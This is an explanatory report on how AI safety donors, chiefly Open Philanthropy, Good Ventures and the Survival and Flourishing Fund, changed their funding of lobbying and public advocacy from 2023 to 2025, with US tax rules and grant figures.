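# How AI safety funders' willingness to pay for public advocacy changed from 2023 to 2025

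## What counts as advocacy, and who paid for it in 2023

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. A few wealthy donors fund much of its non-profit work, and until 2023 they mostly funded research and the training of researchers. That spring, two public statements made the subject political, one demanding a pause in AI development and the other listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk. The donors then had to decide whether to fund persuasion as well.

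Advocacy tries to persuade decision-makers to support a cause or policy. Direct advocacy, or lobbying, means meeting lawmakers or their staff to press for particular policies. For example, employees of the Center for AI Policy visited congressional offices with a draft licensing law for advanced AI. Public advocacy works through citizens. PauseAI US, for instance, holds local workshops where volunteers contact their elected representatives. A think-tank paper that recommends a policy doesn't count as either kind of advocacy until somebody presents it to a lawmaker or the public.

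### The legal forms

A US research institute or think tank is usually a 501(c)(3), a charity under the tax code whose donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not become a "substantial part" of what it does. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal review for Congress, describes two tests of "substantial". The default test has no numerical limit and depends on the facts of each case. A charity can instead choose a spending test, which lets it spend 20% of its first $500,000 of annual expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total.

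On that scale, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on urging the public to contact legislators, which tax lawyers call grassroots lobbying. The grassroots limit is a quarter of the overall limit for charities of every size, so the rules restrict public campaigns for a bill more than meetings about it. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities choose the spending test. The rest are subject to the vaguer standard, which probably makes nervous boards more careful than they need to be.

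Much persuasion falls outside these limits. Non-partisan analysis, testimony requested by a legislature, and discussion of broad social issues that does not address specific legislation generally do not count as lobbying. A charity can therefore spend freely on telling people that AI might kill them. The limits apply when it asks them to support a bill, and sometimes sooner, since articles urging the public to react to general policy positions can count as lobbying even without a bill.

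A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has no such limit. The IRS, the US tax authority, allows it to make lobbying its sole or primary activity and to do some campaign work, so long as campaigning is not its main activity. Its donors generally get no charitable deduction, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money to influence elections. An incorporated non-profit may not contribute to federal candidates from its own funds, so a 501(c)(4) that wants to contribute sets up a PAC, which must follow contribution limits and disclose its donors.

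The lost deduction is only part of the reason 501(c)(4)s struggle to raise money. Large donors tend to give through private foundations, which are not allowed to pay a 501(c)(4) to lobby. A foundation may pay one for charitable work, but as Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) explains, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility". The foundation looks into the grantee's record, signs an agreement that rules out lobbying, and collects reports on how the grantee spent the money. A public charity that does a little lobbying is much easier to support.

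Donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts after taking the tax deduction, work under similar rules. Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* lists payments for non-charitable purposes as prohibited, and many of the permitted payments also require expenditure responsibility under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Many sponsors refuse to fund 501(c)(4)s to avoid the paperwork, and employer matching schemes often exclude them too. Rich people can still give their own money directly. Alliance for Justice's *What to Know About Advocacy Grants* notes that 501(c)(4)s often find it easier to raise lobbying money from individuals and community foundations. The law therefore made some advocacy awkward and more expensive after tax for the largest AI safety donors, but they could still fund it.

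The money is also hard to count because non-profits report their substantial donors to the tax authority, which generally does not publish the names. Totals built from public grant lists will therefore be too low.

### The two statements and their backers

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories also asked legislators for measures including new regulatory authorities, tracking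 of large computing clusters and liability for harm caused by AI.

More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he said were caught in a "race to the bottom".

The second statement came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, on 30 May. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, which made it much easier to sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the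 companies that FLI had asked to stop.

The two bodies had different funders. Early press coverage of the pause letter focused on Elon Musk, who signed it and had given to FLI. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first called his foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "major". The largest donor by far, according to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI a large holding of a joke cryptocurrency, without conditions. A CoinDesk story carried as MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) reports that Buterin expected FLI to get $10–25 million from the gift, but it got about $500 million. GiveRadar's *Future of Life Institute*, which lists tax filings, shows revenue of $549.5 million in 2021 and $4.7 million in 2023. FLI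 could therefore publish the letter without asking any funder's permission, so the letter is poor evidence of what donors wanted to fund in 2023.

CAIS depended far more on current grants, and Open Philanthropy was a major source of them. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) recommends grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and to other donors. Its earliest published support for CAIS was the $5,160,000 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Another $1,433,000 followed in February 2023 for a fellowship, a workshop and research prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). A further $4,025,729 of general support came in April, a month before the statement.

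That makes about $10.6 million in six months, none of it earmarked for a public statement. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy described CAIS's work as technical research and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field). But Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) describes it as "research, field-building, and advocacy", so Open Philanthropy knew by then that some of its general support might pay for advocacy.

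Five months after the statement, Open Philanthropy wound down its relationship with the Center for AI Safety. *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) records $1,866,559, enough for roughly another year of operations, and gives no reason. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, later listed the statement first among the year's achievements in AI, which suggests that the exit was not a penalty for publicity, though the actual reason remains unknown.

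### One large donor and a hole in the field

According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Open Philanthropy had administered about $330 million in grants for reducing extreme AI risks by 2023, making it the field's main grantmaker. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, briefly looked like a rival. It became a large funder of the same kinds of work in 2022 but ended that November, when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in fraud. Some grantees lost money they had been counting on.

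Open Philanthropy's staff had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). Without that money, their estimate of future funding for global catastrophic risks (chiefly AI and pandemics) fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic. If the good done by a total budget F grows as log F, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/F, so halving the budget doubles it. On this reasoning, the remaining opportunities had become more than twice as good.

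Open Philanthropy had more reason to spend in 2023, but it had less money and little staff time. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and had recovered only half of that loss by early 2024. It required catastrophic-risk grants to be more cost-effective, partly to avoid the wasteful spending of the FTX period. Its catastrophic-risk grantmaking had also grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who handled it had only doubled.

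The few other funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in which a panel of recommenders divides money that comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools gifts from many donors. Both were much smaller. In March 2024, Berger still saw "little other philanthropic funding" for work on catastrophic AI risk.

### What Open Philanthropy thought it was paying for

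Open Philanthropy's fullest early statement of its policy is *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published around the start of 2021. In it, Open Philanthropy commits to "practice and influence" as well as research, and to advocacy for intermediate goals that its staff had come to think beneficial. But they had few such goals. For example, they did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the danger or move development to countries with lower safety standards. They called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether success would be good or bad.

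A footnote calculates how the risk of harm affects a grant's cost-effectiveness. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt. So a funder that is willing to have most of its grants achieve nothing can still reasonably reject one that might do harm.

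The post opens with an example of influence that Open Philanthropy admired, in which the public played no part. In 1991 two foundations paid for a study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The president of one foundation arranged for the study's authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and a law to secure the weapons followed within the year. Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2020 fit this pattern, going mostly to universities, think tanks and research institutes. FLI also received grants from 2015 to 2018.

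By 2023 the staff were somewhat surer of their goals. Open Philanthropy reported in an email that year that Luke Muehlhauser, its program officer for AI governance, had shared 12 tentative policy ideas, and that its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was taking leave to work on safety standards for AI companies. But both of the 2023 calls for AI proposals that Berger describes were for research, one on tests of AI agents and the other on forecasting the effects of language models.

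Open Philanthropy was willing to fund political work in other causes. Since 2015 it had been the largest national funder of the American movement to build more housing, and it was a major supporter of the California ballot measure on farm animal welfare that the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. In those causes its staff were confident about which laws they wanted. Its hesitation over AI seems to have come more from doubt about what to advocate than from an objection to advocacy itself.

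### Appealing to the public

In September 2023 the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, held a debate on an AI pause, in which Holly Elmore argued for public advocacy. The pause letter contains a democratic argument for such advocacy, that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Campos and Schiff describe a more tactical motive among the new activists, who wanted public and political attention to counter an industry with far more resources than any charity.

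The natural reply was sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether the work would help or harm. This doubt applies more strongly to a public campaign than to a briefing, because a campaigner cannot easily withdraw a slogan once people have taken it up. The pause letter also showed how quickly campaigners can lose control of how their message is received. Within ten days of the letter's release, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Coulter, 2023) reported complaints from four AI experts whose work the letter had cited.

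New groups still formed in 2023, including the Center for AI Policy and the protest movement PauseAI. SFF later supported both.

### From the statements to the money

In the months after May 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety and the White House issued an executive order on AI. Berger credited Open Philanthropy's grantees with a part in both. It is hard to tell how much the two statements contributed, because other events could also have drawn politicians in. ChatGPT had reached the public in November 2022, GPT-4 appeared a week before the pause letter, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google between the two statements to warn about the technology.

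The order of events is clearer for the donors, and it mostly counts against the idea that the statements made them more willing to give. Buterin's gift and the main CAIS grants came before the statements. Open Philanthropy began reconsidering its budget for catastrophic risks at the end of 2022 and lifted a freeze on new commitments early in 2023, mainly in response to FTX. Berger cites AI's rising prominence as a further reason to spend, because politicians would now consider measures they had once ignored, but he does not single out either statement as the cause.

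It is uncertain whether the money grew in 2023. Campos and Schiff write that funders such as Open Philanthropy "rapidly ramped up" their grants for AI policy after the statements. Berger, who had access to the accounts, reports that total grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not increased much and that the expansion so far was in staff. Berger's report is the better evidence on the total, but policy grants may still have grown within it.

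Late in 2023 the press reported on donor-funded AI policy staff in Washington, and some critics accused Open Philanthropy of undue influence over the debate. Berger replied that questions about its influence were healthy, that the grantees disagreed sharply among themselves and that Open Philanthropy was trying to bring in other funders. The review's only reputational lesson concerns a grant for a manor house near Oxford, which had become a symbol of hypocrisy. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on AI and pandemics over the next few years if enough grants met its standard, though it may have grown more cautious without announcing it.

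## Good Ventures' 2024 cuts and its partial reopening in 2025

Open Philanthropy could plan to spend more on AI, but most of the money belonged to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. This hardly mattered for most of the organisation's first decade, but that changed in June 2024, when their foundation, Good Ventures, said it would stop funding some kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had been recommending.

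### How a grant was made

Open Philanthropy's staff find a project, often through an open call for proposals, and investigate it. They judge whether it clears their "bar", the minimum good per dollar they will accept, and then put it through an internal review. If it passes, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant to Good Ventures, which decides whether to fund it.

The fullest account of what happened next is Muehlhauser (2024), *lukeprog's Quick takes*, together with his debate in the replies with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka recalled that Good Ventures used to reject almost no grants, so applicants whom Open Philanthropy refused could assume that its staff preferred other grants. From 2024, a project could meet Open Philanthropy's standard and still be turned down because Good Ventures did not want to be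 its funder.

In that case the staff look for another donor. Muehlhauser wrote that they regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the past year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had dropped. But these donors have their own preferences and decline most of the recommendations they get.

Habryka thought Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own AI governance and policy team. Berger (2025) later wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. These figures differ partly because Habryka wanted to count only money that would not have moved without Open Philanthropy's advice. Berger also noted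 that the public grants database generally omits other donors' money. If Good Ventures declined to fund a policy group and another donor then funded it on Open Philanthropy's advice, the grant would probably not appear there.

### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, without closing any whole programme. By default it would not enter new causes in the near term, though it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in existing areas. It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and said the cuts did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and they wanted to support fewer strategies and feel more convinced by each.

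The announcement does not mention advocacy, and nothing in it amounts to an exit from advocacy.

The exits were small for Good Ventures. Habryka put its grants on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, and the exits were worth at most about 5% of that, or $30 million a year. Later accounts support his figure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. If the 2025 total was only slightly over $1 billion, the 2024 total was at most about $670 million, and subtracting the 15% from other donors leaves roughly $570 million.

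A cut of that size can still remove most of a small field's funding. Suppose five groups each spend $1 million a year and get 80% of it from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures leaves, the field loses $4 million of its $5 million, while the donor's total giving falls by less than 0.7%. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called 80% a common share among Good Ventures' grantees in AI safety. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2024) guessed that many organisations in the abandoned or neglected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He had just helped to allocate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and estimated that these organisations had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. If returns are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy assumes, losing between a third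 and two-thirds of a field's funding would raise the bar by that much.

### Which exits people documented

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy published no list of the cuts. Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, asked grantees to describe what had happened to them, and Todd drew up his own categories. Together, these two sources describe most of the cuts.

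| Work affected | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Rethink Priorities and other grantees, replying to Tremlett |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern) | Todd; Rethink Priorities, more tentatively |
| Outreach to high-school students | Todd; the head of Leaf, a programme for teenagers |
| The rationality community, including LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Todd; Habryka, for Lightcone |
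| Regulation of explosive economic growth | Todd |
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks | Todd; Muehlhauser, in part |

Most of these have little to do with persuading lawmakers or the public about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an exception, since it shifted from research towards public warnings during 2024, but Todd lists it because of the community it belongs to.

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, for reasons unrelated to the June decision. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be working for an American donor. Open Philanthropy was not funding the Center for AI Safety or its political arm, having made its exit grant to the Center the year before.

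### Right-of-centre AI policy

The limit on conservative groups is the most directly relevant to advocacy, and people disagreed about how far it went. Habryka had written, in a comment he labelled speculative, that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center" because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He expected grantees to avoid conservatives to protect their funding, which he thought would polarise the whole issue.

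When somebody repeated this in Tremlett's thread, Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered "This is false" and gave no evidence. Another commenter pointed to Civita, but Open Philanthropy had supported that think tank for its work on foreign aid with conservative lawmakers in Norway, not the United States. Habryka then had a language model read a list of 151 Open Philanthropy grants from 2024, and it found no right-of-centre American policy group. That test is weak because the list generally leaves out other donors' grants, so it would look much the same whether Open Philanthropy avoided conservative groups or referred them to other donors.

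A few days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He did not say which kinds. He called the boundaries fuzzy and far from Habryka's description, and noted that many Good Ventures grantees, such as the fellows of the Horizon programme, regularly worked with Republicans. The limit was therefore narrower than Habryka had claimed, but it was still awkward because Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

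Muehlhauser argued that it made little practical difference. He said his team had looked for right-of-centre projects for years and regularly recommended them to several other funders, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but that too few proposals were good enough to recommend. Habryka didn't believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had cut it off from most of the people who could do such work. He knew of one or two projects that had eventually found money, and thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them overall. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not rated those projects highly.

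Both accounts could be right. Few people will spend months designing an organisation they expect the main donor to refuse to fund, so a funder with a reputation for avoiding conservatives would receive few good conservative proposals. Muehlhauser's long search is decent evidence that proposals were scarce, but it doesn't show why.

### Moskovitz's reasons and Habryka's objections

Moskovitz defended the cuts in the EA Forum discussion of the announcement. He later deleted his account, and the site now shows his comments as anonymous, alongside anonymous comments by other people, according to Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton's *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. His profile page lists several of his most important comments under his name.

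One reason for the cuts was Moskovitz's limited attention. He wrote that he spends some energy on almost every cause Good Ventures funds, and that this energy is harder to spare when he lacks conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare, which involved small sums. After long thought, he was still not persuaded to fund it over work for chickens, cows or pigs, and the number of small areas like it was growing.

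He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money. He wanted "agency over our grants", and he was tired of learning that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. In another comment, now anonymous but evidently his, he described what can happen to a donor who stays uninvolved in a grantee's work. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group for work that had nothing to do with local prosecutors. The group later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, and many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, though Moskovitz had not voted for him. A public clarification helped only a little.

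Moskovitz objected when people summarised all this as concern for his reputation. He wrote that energy, capacity for stress and political influence were also limited, and more so than capital. He accepted the strain of national political work because he believed in it, even though he worried about retribution, so he would evidently accept the strain of politics for a cause that convinced him. But by his reasoning, funding public advocacy still uses a lot of these scarcer resources, even when the grant is small, because an advocate's job is to say contentious things in public.

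Habryka thought reputation explained most of the change, which he dated to between mid-2023 and early 2024 in his interview with Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton. He argued that a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, the LessWrong post of the interview, said Moskovitz had repeatedly pushed back on this reading. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had disputed particular misinterpretations while confirming "the broad strokes". The commenter then quoted Moskovitz and argued that he had accepted reputation as one factor but found the summary too narrow.

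Habryka also rejected the official explanation that Good Ventures was cutting the number of causes it funded. Lightcone could no longer get a grant, even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still considered a priority. To Habryka, this looked like a blacklist of people and methods. Because nobody would publish the limits, grantees had to guess what they were and would stay well within them.

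Habryka's own organisation had lost its funding, and Open Philanthropy sent only a written response to the interview, so his account of Open Philanthropy's internal workings is one-sided. Moskovitz did concede the point about guessing, at least based on what Habryka told him, and said there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended this effect and said he would try to reduce it. But he declined to explain particular decisions because, in his experience, each explanation gave people on the forum more to attack, and this left cautious grantees with little guidance.

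### Where the AI money went

In his November 2024 statement, Muehlhauser also said that most of the AI spending had gone to developing talent, and to basic knowledge and scientific investigation, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". He attributed this to the staff's uncertainty about how large the risk was, which version of it to worry about most, when it might arrive and what would reduce it. Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason almost four years earlier.

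It did pay for some advocacy, mostly without choosing the message. Its AI staff spent almost no time advocating for particular policies themselves. They funded a wide range of organisations to develop, debate and advocate for policy ideas, and these grantees sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. Muehlhauser personally wanted substantial regulation of the leading AI companies, and organisations to which his team had directed money regularly proposed rules that almost all of those companies seemed to oppose.

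In December he gave a personal view that fits awkwardly with the spending. He called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and thought that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he doubted that argument could achieve much while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused so few deaths. He credited most of the concrete progress he could name, including government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of sight. He thought public argument might be necessary, but only as a small part of the work.

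Habryka guessed, without much confidence, that those quiet achievements had done more harm than good. He thought export controls were feeding an arms race with China and that the company policies had delayed real regulation. He blamed the secrecy, saying that people who could not state their real motive, fear of extinction, had tied their work to more partisan short-term issues, which backfired when the other party took power. He argued that if political will was the bottleneck, public argument had to come first.

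Muehlhauser's position is consistent if public campaigns are poor at creating political will, or if political will comes mainly from events. He offered no estimate of either, but Berger's review of 2024 gives some support for caution about the near term. Berger wrote that politicians had less appetite for AI safety than in 2023 and that California's governor had vetoed the state's main AI safety bill.

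### A grant to a lobbying group

Open Philanthropy's most direct support for persuasion in this period went to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group led by the former congressman Brad Carson. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records $3 million over two years and describes ARI as a "nonprofit advocacy organization". Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists it as a 501(c)(4) that spent $2.1 million on lobbying. According to the same page, ARI also helped organise a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

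The law described earlier bars private foundations from paying a 501(c)(4) to lobby, and this money seems to have come through another organization. Impala, a database of non-profits, lists a $2.9 million grant to ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2024, which is probably the same grant. The Center for Responsible Innovation received a further $3 million over two years for what Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes as issue promotion, policy research and education. The two grants look like the usual American pairing of a lobbying group with an educational charity.

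If Impala's date is right, Open Philanthropy gave ARI millions of dollars for direct advocacy in the same year that Good Ventures made its cuts. ARI worked with both political parties and pressed for regulation through meetings and letters, which probably made it easier to support than a protest movement. The grant is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund lobbying, but much weaker evidence that it was willing to fund public advocacy.

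### The reopening and the growth that followed

On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures had relaxed several of its limits. It would now support work on digital minds. For the time being, it would also consider, case by case, a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. He did not mention the rationality community, invertebrates or high-school outreach. He did not think the practical change was large, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and expected to find money for the best projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

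The following month Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to reflect its growing number of donors. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million. More donors can mean more freedom, but Berger warned in a March 2026 letter that working with them would also bring a temptation to be cautious.

Spending on AI then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also sped up approval, so that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator.

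These totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". They do not list policy as a category, so the growth does not show that spending on advocacy rose. The totals may still include some policy-related work, since Muehlhauser helped recommend one of Coefficient Giving's four example grants, $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The other three are $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for the research laboratory Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. None of the four recipients is an advocacy group.

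Grantmaking in 2025 also leaned towards research. Coefficient Giving says its technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million that year. If the larger totals include all of those grants, technical safety accounts for about 60% of the overall increase, and other funding grew from $122 million to $194 million. Coefficient Giving has not said how much of its money pays for advocacy, but in 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

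## Other donors and funds that paid for advocacy

An advocacy group that could not get money from Good Ventures had few other funders to ask. SFF, Jaan Tallinn's grant programme, was the most open of them and publishes the best records. FLI, which Tallinn co-founded, spent mostly on its own campaigning but made some grants. Most of the others funded only charities or gave largely in private.

### What each funder would pay for

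Longview Philanthropy directs money mostly by advising rich donors on where to give. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, but does not publish most of its grants, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to advocacy. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, gave roughly $30 million in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, pools money from several donors to make fast grants. It raised about $30 million in three years and has not reported how much it has spent.

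The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million over 16 months, an average of about $37,000 each. A grant of that size can support a researcher for part of a year, but not a Washington office. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs donate, leaves 501(c)(4)s out of its AI recommendations, but it will fund a charity's work to influence opinion. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling about $1.16 million. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 of this for polling and press work in defence of the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the rest paid for tests of AI models and coordination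 among policy groups.

| Funder | What it paid for, 2023–2025 | 501(c)(4) groups | Published grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Mostly research; one advocacy group in 2023, five in 2024, four in 2025 | Funds them | Full lists with amounts |
| Future of Life Institute | Its own campaigns throughout; policy research in 2023, a youth advocacy group in 2024, media, faith and family projects in 2025 | One known grant | A selection |
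| Longview Philanthropy | Donors' grants, with no public breakdown by year | None listed | Few |
| Macroscopic Ventures | AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, with no breakdown by year | No known policy | Running total |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Urgent gaps, from 2023 | No known policy | Total spending not reported |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects in all three years | None known | Most, often late |
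| Founders Pledge | Charities only in its AI recommendations | Refuses them | Yes, for its own fund |

### How SFF's panel divides the money

SFF allocates grants through a simulation rather than a panel vote. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional sum would do at every organisation that applies. As Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains, an algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money, each time to the application where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their estimates and run the simulation again. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

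Suppose two SFF recommenders control $500,000 each. One thinks a campaign group's first $300,000 would do more good than anything else on the list, and the other thinks the group is useless. The first gives it $300,000 and then moves on to her next choice. The second spends his share elsewhere but cannot undo her grant. If SFF averaged their estimates instead, a research group that both considered fairly good might easily rank above the campaign group.

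SFF intends this result. Its announcements describe a process that favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so one recommender can secure a grant that others would reject, unless Tallinn removes it. A recommender who objects may publicly disown a grant, but this does not stop it. For example, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, a grant that at least two recommenders disowned.

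In 2024 SFF divided its recommenders into a main track of six people and two tracks of three, called Freedom and Fairness. It also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates. In 2025 the Freedom track gave the youth advocacy group Encode $504,000, the main track gave it $12,000, and the Fairness track and the simulated recommender gave it nothing. SFF publishes totals only by track, so it is unclear how many of the three Freedom recommenders wanted the grant.

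Under the average, less money went to advocacy in general. In 2025 the four advocacy groups on the list got about 5% of the money under the average, compared with about 10% from the human recommenders. In 2024 the figures were about 8% and 11.5%. An ordinary committee that looked for consensus would probably have funded less advocacy, even with the same members.

Tallinn signed the pause letter, and Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that recommenders judge charities by Tallinn's goals. His published goals include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Tallinn was therefore more certain than Open Philanthropy's staff about which policies he wanted.

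### What SFF gave to advocacy groups each year

SFF's grant lists are the best available evidence of whether a funder's willingness to pay for advocacy changed. The count below includes grants to groups whose main work is lobbying or campaigning on AI. It excludes think tanks, journalism and research groups that also do some advocacy. The amounts are those SFF recommended in its regular rounds.

| Year | All grants | To advocacy groups | Share | Recipients |
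|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $29.7 million | $0.42 million | 1.4% | Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| 2024 | $19.0 million | $2.13 million | 11.2% | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Center for AI Policy, AI Policy Institute, Encode, The Midas Project |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | $3.31 million | 9.6% | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project |

The increase after 2023 is large under other ways of counting too. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) includes no lobbying or campaign group. That year's second announcement also covers Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme financed mainly by Tallinn. Lightspeed gave $88,900 to Holly Elmore's campaign for an AI moratorium, $30,000 to another moratorium project, $20,000 to PauseAI and $250,000 to Campaign for Responsible AI. Including all of Lightspeed's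 spending raises the advocacy share for 2023 to only about 2%.

In 2024, SFF also made grants outside its regular rounds through an Initiative Committee, including $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute. With all the committee's grants included, the 2024 share is 9.6%, the same as in 2025.

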